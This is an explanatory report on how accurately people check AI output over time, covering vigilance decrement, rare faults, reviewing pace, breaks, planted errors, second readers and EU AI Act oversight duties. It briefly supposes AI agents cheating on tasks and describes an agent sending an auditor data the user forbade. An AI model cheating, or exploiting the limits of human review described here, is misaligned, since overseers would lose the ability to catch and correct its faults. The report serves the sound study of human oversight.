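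All of these figures are self-reports from a survey, so they can't show that oversight caused the strain. People who supervise several agents may have more demanding jobs in other ways. The survey also links brain fry to more errors by employees, but it did not test anyone on work with known errors. How exhausted people feel may not indicate how accurately they check.

Some of the strain may come from the volume of output. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Much of the output presumably goes unread, and a hit rate for the part people do read would not account for errors in the rest.

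### How rare the faults are

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the share of faults that a reviewer of AI output misses probably depends on how common faults are. That varies with the model, the work and what counts as a fault. For example, if one AI agent cheated on 1 per cent of its tasks and another on 60 per cent, a reviewer would probably miss a larger share of the first agent's cheating.

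For a reviewer, a fault rate of 1 in 100 items is well within the range where experiments find a low-prevalence effect, while 60 in 100 is far above it. It is hard to tell from tests which rate is closer to that of ordinary work, because a scenario written to provoke cheating will probably produce more of it. A model can also make mistakes that don't involve cheating, such as getting a refund wrong.

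Data from ordinary work give only a rough idea of how often a reviewer would find an action worth stopping. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI, of which the automated reviewer examined 720 and refused 7. A refusal isn't a confirmed fault, and the reviewer may have let some faults through. If its decisions were all correct, a person examining the same 720 actions would have found about one in 100 worth stopping.

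The rate also depends on what the reviewer treats as one item. Seven refusals in 10,000 actions is 0.07 per cent. If an agent takes 100 actions to finish a job, and the refusals are scattered at random, about 7 per cent of finished jobs will contain at least one. Someone who approves each action separately therefore finds refusals in a much smaller share of items than someone who reviews whole jobs. But each job contains more to search, so reviewing whole jobs isn't necessarily easier.

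### No measured curve over hours

None of these studies followed people for several hours while they checked AI output with known errors in it. Anthropic's data on its testers come closest, but the company counted their requests instead of their hours. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests pile up, but assumes the shape of that decline. A study of real reviewers would, to Turan's knowledge, provide the first measured fatigue curve for reviewing agents' actions.

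Such a study would have to be large. Suppose reviewers check 60 items an hour, one item in 100 contains a known error, and their hit rate falls from 80 per cent in the first hour to 70 per cent in the sixth. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall, researchers would need about 290 errors in each of the two hours. At 0.6 errors per reviewer per hour, that would take about 480 working days of review. Putting an error in one item in ten would cut that to about 48 days, but errors would then probably be much more common than in the reviewers' normal work.

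## Whether the findings limit the hours of AI output a person can check

Nobody has measured how well people find AI errors over a full working day, so any limit on their hours has to rest largely on evidence from other kinds of work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* asserts that a radiologist with a very accurate AI will, "after the hundredth scan", drift from evaluating the image to confirming the AI's answer, but it cites no data on scans. English mammogram readers did not find significantly fewer cancers even by the 200th woman, though they were judging images and not a machine's answers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but, as Hallsworth points out in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, does not say how long people can keep it up.

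The argument for a limit has four premises:

1. Detection falls with time on task.
2. Reviewing AI output resembles the tasks in which it falls.
3. The fall is large compared with what a fresh reviewer misses.
4. Breaks and pacing cannot remove it.

If all four are true, the argument concludes, a person has a fixed number of reliable hours a day.

### Whether detection falls

Laboratory experiments since the 1940s have found that people detect less as a task goes on. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a drop of 15 per cent within 30 minutes on a monotonous task. People may also get worse at judging text. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged whether news items were fake, and their accuracy fell from 71.2 per cent in their first ten answers to 60.9 per cent in answers 21 to 30. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people who build software with AI agents said they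 became less careful over time and clicked through familiar permission prompts. Anthropic's testers were also much less likely to refuse a dangerous command after 50 or more requests.

The fake-news result is exploratory. It pools answers from everyone, so people who dropped out early contributed to the first figure but not the second. The same participants recognised AI-written text with a steady accuracy of about 56 per cent, but a score that close to guessing has little room to fall. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its judges compared pairs of texts and got neither better nor worse during a session, but they chose the two kinds of text almost equally often.

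Evidence from real work is much scarcer than laboratory evidence. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, but knew of only four earlier ones that had tested it in real work. One, a wartime report, found that detection fell after 30 minutes among radar operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft. A later study of 16 radar operators mixed simulated aircraft data into live traffic and found no fall. The other two were the airport study of sessions of up to an hour, which found little difference, and the Norwegian mammogram study, which found a small decline. Those four don't include the 2016 airport analysis, in which screeners missed more weapons over time when bags came quickly.

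A study that finds no significant fall in detection may still have missed a real one. Sixteen radar operators are too few to rule out a moderate decline, and the English mammogram data are compatible with a loss of one cancer in ten. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that detection holds up in real work, or that it always falls. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes the long-standing view that the demands of a task determine whether detection falls, how soon and how far. On that view, the case for limiting hours depends on whether reviewing AI output makes the same demands as keeping watch.

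### How AI review compares with a watch

The table compares five tasks. The entries describe typical conditions, and any of them can differ from one workplace to another.

| | Clock test | Baggage screening | Mammography | Code review | Approving an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the target stay visible? | No, it passes in about a second | Yes, until the screener decides | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the evidence may lie in earlier steps |
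| Who sets the pace? | The apparatus | The screener, under pressure from the queue | The reader | The reviewer, under pressure from deadlines | The agent decides when to ask, the user how long to look |
| Event rate | 60 movements a minute | Roughly 5 bags a minute | 1 or 2 women a minute | A few hundred lines an hour | Irregular, often under 40 seconds a decision |
| How well defined is the target? | Exactly | Many known kinds of object | Fairly well, with doubtful cases | Loosely: anything that makes the code wrong | Poorly: it depends on what the user wanted |
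| Feedback | None in the basic test | Immediate for projected weapons, rare for real ones | Within weeks for recalls, years for misses | Late or never | Usually only if harm becomes visible |
| Prevalence | 1 in 150 | 1 to 4% for projected weapons, far lower for real ones | About 1% | Unknown and variable | Perhaps 1%, but poorly known |
| Need for understanding | Almost none | Recognising objects | Expert judgment of images | High | High, including what the agent did earlier |

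Reviewing code or a finished document has little in common with the clock test except that faults may be rare. A wrong clause stays in a contract until someone changes it, so the reviewer can go back to it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that mammogram readers did not show the usual decline partly because the evidence stays available and they control the pace. Reviewers of AI-written code usually have both advantages. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who rarely watched their agents at work and mostly reviewed the code afterwards. Twelve worked for the same company, and they tended to give agents small tasks, so live watching may be more common elsewhere.

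Lasting evidence helps only if the reviewer looks at it and understands it. In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one developer described their own understanding of an agent's code as "very surface level" because they had not written it. Developers also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, since the agent might have changed other parts of the code. To save effort, some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or checked the agent's plan instead of its work. Such a review can miss a defect that the tests don't cover as easily in the first ten minutes as in the eighth hour.

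A person who approves an agent's actions one by one can also miss a harmful request because it can look harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look right, and only the earlier steps show that the report contains the rows the user prohibited.

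In the experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in sessions of about 20 minutes. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds to decide. A second group, who also saw the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps, approved 32.5 per cent and took 39 seconds. A third group, who saw the same facts as the second arranged around the consequence of the action, approved 24 per cent and took 33 seconds, although the difference between the second and third groups could be due to chance.

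The third group was slightly more cautious, since it also approved fewer safe requests (86 per cent, compared with 92 per cent with the conventional prompt). But the extra information also helped people tell unsafe requests from safe ones, since the signal detection formulas give a d′ of about 1.3 for the conventional prompt and 1.8 for the best display. Even with that display, people who had been working for less than half an hour approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

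Persuasive output can also mislead a rested reviewer. Hallsworth argues that language models explain and qualify their answers so fluently that they seem to be checking themselves, which may lead a reviewer to check less carefully. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment in which a display that helped people find errors in an agent's record faster also increased their false confidence. If faults are also rare, reviewers will probably miss more of them because of the low-prevalence effect.

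All of these failures can happen in a short session, so they are a reason to expect misses but not, by themselves, to limit hours. They could still get worse with time, because people whose attention is weakening would probably start missing errors of meaning before misspellings. The typists who proofread on paper for six hours without missing more errors as time went on were looking mainly for misspellings, so their results don't rule this out.

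### The size of the fall

A fall in detection matters most where a fresh reviewer misses almost nothing. A reviewer whose hit rate drops from 98 to 88 per cent misses six times as many faults. Screeners in the 2016 airport analysis missed only 6 per cent of projected weapons at first, so a 7-point fall in their hit rate more than doubled their misses.

Fresh reviewers of AI output have missed far more than that. The programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues failed to fix 61 per cent of hidden defects. Anthropic's testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent late in it. Their refusal rate fell by more than two-thirds, but the share they missed rose only from about 83 to 95 per cent. At the early rate, they would still have missed about seven-eighths as many commands as they did late in the session.

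In a made-up example, a reviewer checks 320 items in eight hours, spending 90 seconds on each, and 16 of the items (5 per cent) are faulty. If the hit rate stays at 0.80, the reviewer misses 3.2 faults. If it falls steadily from 0.80 to 0.70 over the day, the average is 0.75 and the reviewer misses 4.0.

If the reviewer instead spends only 45 seconds on each item, they get through 640. Under the random-search formula, a hit rate of 0.80 at 90 seconds means that finding a fault takes about 56 seconds on average. At 45 seconds the hit rate falls to 0.55, so the reviewer misses 14.3 of the 32 faults.

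| The reviewer's day | Items checked | Faults present | Faults missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady hit rate of 0.80 | 320 | 16 | 3.2 | 20% |
| Hit rate slides from 0.80 to 0.70 | 320 | 16 | 4.0 | 25% |
| Half the time per item | 640 | 32 | 14.3 | 45% |

In this example, pace matters much more than hours. A tiring reviewer's hit rate would have to fall from 0.80 to about 0.31 by the end of the day for that reviewer to miss as large a share of faults as the hurried one. A reviewer who never tired but spent 78 seconds on each item instead of 90 would miss as many faults as the one whose hit rate fell to 0.70.

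Hurrying is sometimes the better choice. If all 640 items will go out whether or not anyone checks them, a reviewer who carefully checks half of them will let through 19.2 faults (3.2 from the checked half and 16 from the rest), while one who hurries through them all will let through 14.3. Two careful reviewers, each checking half, would let through 6.4, so the best remedy is more reviewing time, if the organisation can afford it.

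The formula may exaggerate or understate the effect of pace. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies it to checking AI drafts and lists its assumptions, including that a draft contains at most one fault that matters and that the chance of finding a fault not yet found is the same in every second. An expert who knows where faults usually are may miss fewer extra faults by hurrying than the formula predicts, while someone who has to understand a file before noticing anything wrong may miss far more. If the reviewer spends the first 40 of the 90 seconds understanding the item and the other 50 searching, cutting the total to 45 leaves 5 seconds for the search, and the reviewer misses about 27 of the 32 faults.

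*The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* cites a study of cervical screening in which the time laboratory staff spent on each slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7. The share of slides they reported as abnormal fell from 10.4 to 8.3 per cent, and false negatives rose from 3.8 to 7.0 per cent. If the false-negative figures are shares of the abnormal slides, the random-search formula would predict a rise to about 8.9 per cent, somewhat above the actual 7.0.

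American rules for screening cytology slides limit pace as well as volume. According to *Informatics applied to cytology*, nobody may screen more than 100 slides in eight hours or more than 12.5 an hour, which allows nearly five minutes a slide. The limits are higher for slides that a computer has already screened, because people then have less of each slide to examine. A similar rule for AI output would need a standard unit of work, but AI outputs vary much more than slides do, from a ten-line change to a program to a 60-page contract.

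Lijo shows how a limit on volume can arise even if reviewers never tire. In one example, finding a fault takes five minutes of checking on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it adds 600 minutes of work later. If 5 per cent of drafts are faulty, the checking time that minimises the total time spent is about 8.9 minutes per draft, which allows at most 54 drafts in eight hours. If 1 per cent are faulty, it is less than a minute. Below about 0.85 per cent, checking takes more time than it saves. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below this threshold, the reviewer would have to check 352 drafts in a row and find no faults. Lijo tested parts of this model on an AI reviewer, not on people.

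### Whether breaks and pacing can remove the fall

Breaks can remove at least some declines. In Mackworth's experiment, half an hour's rest fully restored detection. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite several laboratory studies in which breaks, whether chosen or imposed, reduced the decline, and one in which they did not help. Unlike radar operators, reviewers of documents and code can usually stop for ten minutes without missing anything.

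Breaks at freely chosen times help only if people notice that they need them. The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment were usually confident even when they had missed a defect, but their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen who caught one hidden defect and missed another rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task in which they caught the defect. They gave these ratings after finishing, so it is unclear whether they could have noticed the difference in time to take a break.

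A short break is also less likely to help with tiredness from a ten-hour shift or a night without sleep. The radiology evidence, though mixed, gives some reason to limit very long shifts. But such a limit would apply to the whole working day, because someone who spends nine hours in meetings and then reviews code for one hour may be tired.

Scrutiny can also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between the earliest and latest tenths of the reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise over the period, so the reviewers were probably not becoming more lenient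 in general.

Yu and colleagues consider habit the most likely explanation, but they did not directly measure the code's quality. The agents received updates during the study, so reviewers may have been right to approve more of their work. If habit was the cause, nights and weekends off did not reverse it, which supports the claim that rest has limits. This would not support a daily limit on hours, because a reviewer in the sixth month could approve too readily from the first item of the morning.

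Pacing works only if reviewers have time to slow down. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners said they sometimes skipped review altogether when under time pressure. A quota of 640 items in an eight-hour day leaves an average of 45 seconds an item, even if reviewers are officially free to take as long as they like.

### Turning a decline into a number of hours

Even if all four premises were true, someone would still have to decide how many misses are acceptable before setting a limit in hours. In the example above, the share missed rises evenly from 20 to 30 per cent over eight hours. If the reviewer must stop when it reaches 25 per cent, the limit is four hours. At 22 per cent the limit is a little over an hour and a half, and at 30 per cent it is the full eight. If the 25 per cent standard applies to the day's average instead, the reviewer can work all eight hours.

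The case for a daily limit depends on when detection declines as well as by how much. In Teichner's laboratory studies, nearly all of the usual loss happened within 35 minutes. If AI review followed that curve, reviewers would be about as accurate in the second hour as in the eighth. Managers could reasonably require a break every half hour or accept lower accuracy, but the curve would not justify stopping people after four hours. A daily limit makes most sense if detection keeps falling or drops sharply after a certain time, but nobody has shown either pattern for AI review.

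### The kinds of AI review closest to a watch

Live supervision of an agent that operates a computer screen most resembles Mackworth's clock task. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people using a minimal "watch mode" that let them observe an agent's actions and approve or veto them. Most clicks are harmless, and if the agent doesn't wait for approval, it sets the pace and a wrong click may be visible only briefly. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which supervising such agents helped people avoid manipulative web pages but narrowed their attention and increased their mental load. Watching a live feed of an agent's log would be similar, although the supervisor could scroll back.

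Answering a rapid series of permission requests is less like the clock test, because each request remains until the person answers it. But the person doesn't control when requests arrive, most are routine, and pressing the same key soon becomes a habit. Reviewing a finished report or program is the least like the test, unless the reviewer only skims it.

Hallsworth distinguishes between people overloaded by the effort of checking AI output and people bored by watching a system that is nearly always right, and thinks the two groups need almost opposite remedies. Someone struggling to follow a complicated program may need less to review, while someone watching an agent fill in forms may need more to do. Setting the same limit on hours for both jobs would ignore this difference.

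### An experiment that could give a number

A defensible limit on hours would have to come from a study of ordinary employees checking the kind of AI output they normally handle, with known errors placed in it at random positions. Some errors should be easy to see, such as a wrong date, and others should require reasoning, such as a program that mishandles refunds. The researchers would also need plenty of items known to be sound, so that they could count false alarms and distinguish a stricter criterion for flagging errors from lost sensitivity (d′).

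The researchers would assign session length and pace independently and at random. For example, some people would review for six hours with only a lunch break, and others for the same total time with ten minutes off every hour. Half of each group would review 20 items an hour and the other half 40. If reviewers set their own pace, some might speed up during the afternoon, and the researchers could not separate the effect of long hours from the effect of hurrying. Reviewers would have to complete their assigned hours unless they were unwell, so that tired people did not drop out of the results.

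Two further precautions would help identify the cause of any fall in accuracy. Half the reviewers would see the items in reverse order, as in the English mammography trial, so that difficult items did not all come late. Some reviewers would start in the morning and others after four hours of different work. If the late starters were less accurate in their first hour of review, that would point to fatigue or the time of day rather than time on task.

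The software should record how long people spend on each item and which parts they open. Mitchell and colleagues suggest two warning signs in these records: review time that falls while the approval rate stays the same, and review time that does not increase when an agent's work becomes more complex. The planted errors would show whether these signs predict misses. If they do, an employer could use them to tell when each reviewer needs to stop, which might be more useful than one limit for everybody.

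The organisation would have to choose its standard before seeing the results. Suppose it will accept six hours of review if the hit rate in the sixth hour is no more than 5 percentage points below the rate in the first. If the true rate is 80 per cent in both hours, the researchers would need about 790 known errors in each hour to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the standard is met. If each reviewer checks 40 items an hour and one item in 20 contains an error, 40 reviewers would encounter 800 errors in each of the two hours over ten working days. The study would need to be larger if some reviewers tired much faster than others.

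One error in 20 may still be far more than reviewers normally see, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The researchers could test this by giving another group one error in 100, although that group would need five times as many working days to encounter the same number of errors. They should also repeat the measurements after several months, in case reviewers have become used to approving the agent's work. The result would apply to one kind of work at a stated pace. For instance, people checking 20 contracts an hour might stay within 5 percentage points of their first-hour hit rate for all six hours, while people checking 40 an hour might drop by more than 5 points by the third hour.

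## Breaks, planted errors and other ways to keep checking accurate

Organisations that already rely on people to check AI output have to choose safeguards before anyone has measured how long reviewers stay accurate. Most of the possible safeguards come from other inspection work. Some help people tell faulty items from sound ones, some make them search for longer, and some only make them readier to report faults. The last kind also produces more false alarms, which somebody has to investigate.

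### Rest and changes of task

Mackworth's observers recovered completely after half an hour off, but few employers would allow that much rest every hour. Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras thought a much shorter interruption might work. They suggested that people stop attending to a goal they have kept in mind for too long, much as they stop noticing the feel of their clothes, and that briefly dropping the goal would restore their attention to it. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find* describes their 2011 experiment, in which 84 people in four groups did a repetitive task for 50 minutes. Performance fell in three groups but not in the one that twice had to respond to digits memorised beforehand.

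A much larger experiment found no such benefit. Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, gave 498 people a visual vigilance task, during which some briefly switched to another task. Sensitivity fell and responses slowed equally in every group. Ariga and Lleras's result is more likely to be a fluke than this one, because their groups had only about 21 people each.

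Complete rest seems to restore vigilance better than a change of task. In *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015), 521 students watched ovals flash every 1.2 seconds and responded to those slightly further from the centre of the screen. After three and a half minutes, they rested, did another task or carried on for about 105 seconds, then returned to the ovals. Their sensitivity (A′, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.860 to 0.913 after a rest and fell from 0.874 to 0.831 without an interruption. It rose slightly after a verbal memory task, though this could be due to chance, and hardly changed after a spatial memory task or a different vigilance task.

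The researchers had predicted roughly this order from the theory that watching depletes particular mental resources. But the whole session lasted only seven minutes. The resting students also saw a countdown, because people who don't know when a break will end may spend it watching for the restart.

Other experiments have found more benefit in a change of task. *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* (Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki) cites *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand* (Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues, 2016) as evidence that both rest and a different task can reduce the decline. In Chen and colleagues' own experiment, 45 students pressed a key for every digit except 3. Accuracy fell among those who worked straight through, but not significantly among those who spent three minutes watching a landscape film or doing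 another task. A model of the responses suggested that rest preserved people's ability to recognise when not to press, while the other task made them more cautious. Mind wandering rose in all three groups.

In *Give me a break!* (2022), Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues combined studies of breaks of up to ten minutes. People felt less tired afterwards, by about a third of a standard deviation. Performance improved by 0.16 standard deviations overall, which could be due to chance, and the gain was statistically significant only for less demanding mental tasks. Longer breaks helped performance more. So a reviewer may feel refreshed after five minutes away from a difficult contract without finding more of its errors.

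### Imposed and self-chosen breaks

Experiments have not shown that the European break schedule for baggage screeners is better than others. In *Work design for airport security officers* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019), students did as well when they chose their own breaks. The professionals tested by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) did as well with no breaks.

In the 2020 experiment, accuracy did not fall even among screeners who worked without breaks, so breaks could hardly have improved it. The 2019 experiment had only 72 participants across three schedules, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Letting people choose their breaks seems to do no obvious harm over an hour. Neither experiment tested whether reviewers would choose well in the sixth hour of a workday with a quota to meet.

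### Feedback and incentives

Giving people their scores reduced the decline for Mackworth's observers and for Robison's students. But Caruso and colleagues found that when targets are rare, feedback after every search can make people more cautious about reporting one. Inspectors are told they are correct nearly every time they say "no", so they have little reason to start saying "yes".

False feedback can push the criterion the other way. In one experiment, Schwark and colleagues told people that they had missed a target in a fifth of the displays they had correctly passed. People then found more real targets but also raised more false alarms. Kunar and colleagues got the same result by exaggerating people's miss rates, so they also tried false feedback about both kinds of error. This did not reduce misses, and false alarms still rose.

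Honest appeals had mixed results in the same series of experiments. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people search for letters but not for cancers in mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the task reduced missed cancers. But the participants had no medical training, whereas radiologists presumably already know why finding cancers matters.

Rewards can direct attention to rare faults. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) had people look for several kinds of target under a time limit. When rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer than when all targets earned the same. How often a target appeared still had more influence than its reward, and two earlier studies of rewards had contradictory results. An employer could give more credit for finding a serious error than for finding a misspelling.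 The employer would also need to count false alarms, since rewarding finds alone encourages people to flag everything.

### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped.

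*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which people searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2 per cent of which held a target, without feedback. Among these, the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 bags, half of them with a target, and told people whether their answers in those blocks were right. With these blocks, people missed rare targets no more often than common ones. False alarms also increased, while d′, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets, stayed about the same. The improvement therefore came from a looser criterion, meaning that people were more willing to report a target.

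Two later studies, of baggage screeners and of people who examine cervical samples, also found a rise in d′. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts can restore sensitivity only in tasks where low prevalence reduces it. The effect wears off within a few dozen items, so the bursts have to be frequent. In the 2007 experiment, the bursts added 400 bags to every 1,000, which would be a lot of extra work for an office whose reviewers are already short of time.

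### Planted targets

Mixing planted targets into the work keeps prevalence high throughout, without separate bursts. Airports already do this with threat image projection, mainly to measure and train screeners. Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets, which they called catch trials, could replace the second reader in breast screening.

In one arrangement, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved was used to search extra images that each contained a planted target. Real targets appeared in 4 per cent of the test images. Adding about 71 extra images for every 100 test images raised the share of images with a target to 44 per cent. The searchers knew about the planted targets and got feedback on them.

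Hits rose in both experiments, but so did false alarms. When the targets were letters, there was weak evidence of a higher d′, and people took 22.8 seconds to call an image clear, compared with 13.5 seconds under double screening. When the targets looked more like tumours, d′ did not improve, the time to call an image clear hardly changed, and false alarms nearly tripled to about 20 per cent. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their searchers were mostly students, with only 14 in each experiment, so the result is not conclusive for radiologists.

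Planted errors may still be useful for measurement. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in AI agents' output and using a miss to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But acting on a single miss would often send alert people on breaks. A reviewer who sees 12 planted errors a day and steadily catches 80% of them will still miss 2.4 a day on average. One who catches 70% will miss 3.6, so a manager would need many days of results to tell the two reviewers apart. Somebody also has to make sure that every planted error is removed before the work goes to a customer.

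### A second reader

If two readers each find 80 per cent of faults and their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.20 × 0.20, or 4 per cent. But some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose one fault in ten is invisible to both readers, and each finds eight-ninths of the rest, so that each still finds 80 per cent overall. Together they will miss about 11 per cent. For any two readers who each find 80 per cent, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16r, where r is the correlation between their misses.

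The result also depends on what happens when the readers disagree. The table uses the earlier batch of 1,000 items, with 50 faults and a false alarm rate of 0.10 for each reader. It assumes false alarms are independent and a third reader is as accurate as the first two.

| Arrangement | Faults missed if all misses are independent | Faults missed if 5 are invisible to everyone | Sound items flagged |
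|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 10 | 10 | 95 |
| Two readers, either can flag | 2 | 5.6 | 181 |
| Two readers, a third settles disagreements | 5.2 | 6.5 | 27 |

The 4 per cent figure applies only if one reader's objection is enough to flag an item, a rule that nearly doubles the false alarms. A third reader removes most of those false alarms but also overrules some correct objections. If the readers miss items independently, the team's d′ rises from 2.12 to about 2.6 when either reader can flag an item, and to 3.2 with a third reader. A second reader can therefore improve the team's sensitivity even though neither person sees any better.

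Experiments with rare targets suggest that two people checking the same items miss some of the same targets. Chen and Howe report that pairs in the 2007 study missed about as many targets as their better member alone. Kunar and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that double reading helps. Both can be right, because the better member of a pair misses fewer targets than the average person. Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which pairs missed significantly fewer cancers than single readers.

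Making the readers' work less alike should help, though in the English mammography trial, reversing the order of cases for one reader did not increase the number of cancers found. Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe how misses fell when different people searched for different kinds of target. For a contract, one reviewer could check the figures and another the clauses. Two reviewers who start from the same persuasive AI summary are more likely to miss the same errors.

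### Choosing reviewers or changing the question

Peltier and Becker suggest choosing people who search well, because improving everyone else has proved difficult. They gave 141 students a search task with 10 per cent prevalence and other tests. Five measures together explained more than half the variation in accuracy. The best single predictor was the same search at 50 per cent prevalence, which had a correlation of 0.67 and alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation. A short test on realistic work may therefore be more useful than a general test of attention. People who did well also took longer to decide that nothing was there, which suggests a higher quitting threshold.

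Changing the question that reviewers answer may also help. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people had to pick out the object most like a target in every display, even when no target was present. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect in three experiments, each with about 40 adults. A code reviewer could similarly name the most doubtful line in every change before approving it. The result may not carry over to code review, because the experiments used visual displays, and faulty code may not resemble any particular target.

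### Sorting by software

Software can raise prevalence without planted errors by choosing which items people see. Suppose 10,000 items include 100 faults, and software flags 90 of the faulty items and 990 of the fault-free ones. Prevalence among the 1,080 flagged items is 8.3 per cent, up from 1 per cent. At roughly the miss rates Fleck and Mitroff found, people would find 69 faults by searching everything and 73 by searching only the flagged items. They would also have about a ninth as many items to search, so they could spend longer on each.

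Unless someone samples the items that the software set aside, the ten faults among them will be missed, and the combined hit rate can't exceed 90 per cent however careful the reviewers are. Sampling gives only weak protection. A person who checked 500 of the 8,920 set-aside items at random, without missing anything, would still have a 56 per cent chance of finding no faults.

Most alarms in this example are false, since only one flagged item in 12 is faulty. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021) cites several studies in which people followed alarms more readily when a larger share were correct. Stricter software would make alarms more trustworthy but leave more faults unflagged. Chavaillaz and colleagues found that giving students optional computer cues did not improve detection and made them less inclined to report a weapon.

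### Limits in cervical screening

The American cap of 100 cervical slides in eight hours is the clearest legal limit on checking work. Congress passed the law behind it in 1988, after newspapers reported on laboratories that rushed staff through smear tests. The cap is not meant as a target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener and review it at least every six months, and the laboratory must re-examine at least a tenth of the slides that screeners pass as normal.

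The cap seems to be based more on expert judgment than on measurements of how misses change over a day. The evidence for limiting pace is better. In the cervical study described earlier, false negatives rose as the time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7. Those speeds correspond to about 96 and 130 slides in eight hours, so the cap is close to the slower, more accurate pace. The study does not show that errors are more likely on slides read later in the day.

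British guidance covers breaks from the microscope and does not set a legal limit on the number of slides. The experiments on rest support it only indirectly, because they tested people on simple displays instead of cells. British laboratories now test samples for the virus that causes most cervical cancer and examine under the microscope only those that test positive. This raises the proportion of abnormal slides, much as software sorting does, so the old break schedule may no longer be suitable.

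Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, note that no agreed standards exist for how long people should monitor continuously. They believe attention may have a fixed biological limit, and cite studies in which performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes. They say time on task explained most of the variation in performance in many of these studies. This probably overstates the importance of time on task, because the statistic they cite, partial eta squared, leaves out variation from other sources, such as stable differences between people.

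### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or stop the system. Another article requires organisations using these systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

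Article 14 sets no limit on hours or on the number of cases, and no minimum hit rate. Oversight measures must suit the risks and the context, so a regulator could perhaps argue that nobody can effectively oversee 640 decisions a day. The article requires a second reader only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

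These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Measures tried on reviewers of AI output

Better displays have the most direct support. In the 2026 experiment by Hossain and colleagues, fuller approval prompts helped people tell unsafe requests from safe ones. Dissanayake and colleagues tested programmers and showed them their results halfway through. The programmers found more hidden defects afterward, but all of them got this feedback, so practice could account for some or all of the gain.

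Anthropic's automated checker stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. The comparison supports replacing approval prompts with software, but it did not test whether the software makes a human reviewer more accurate.

Companies and researchers have planted errors to measure how well people check AI output, but these studies did not test whether planting errors regularly keeps reviewers accurate. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, dividing long jobs into shifts and an additional human review of consequential actions. These proposals come from other fields, and they report no trial of them with people who oversee AI agents. They also warn that collecting data on how people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know this may learn to spot the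 planted errors without checking the rest any better.
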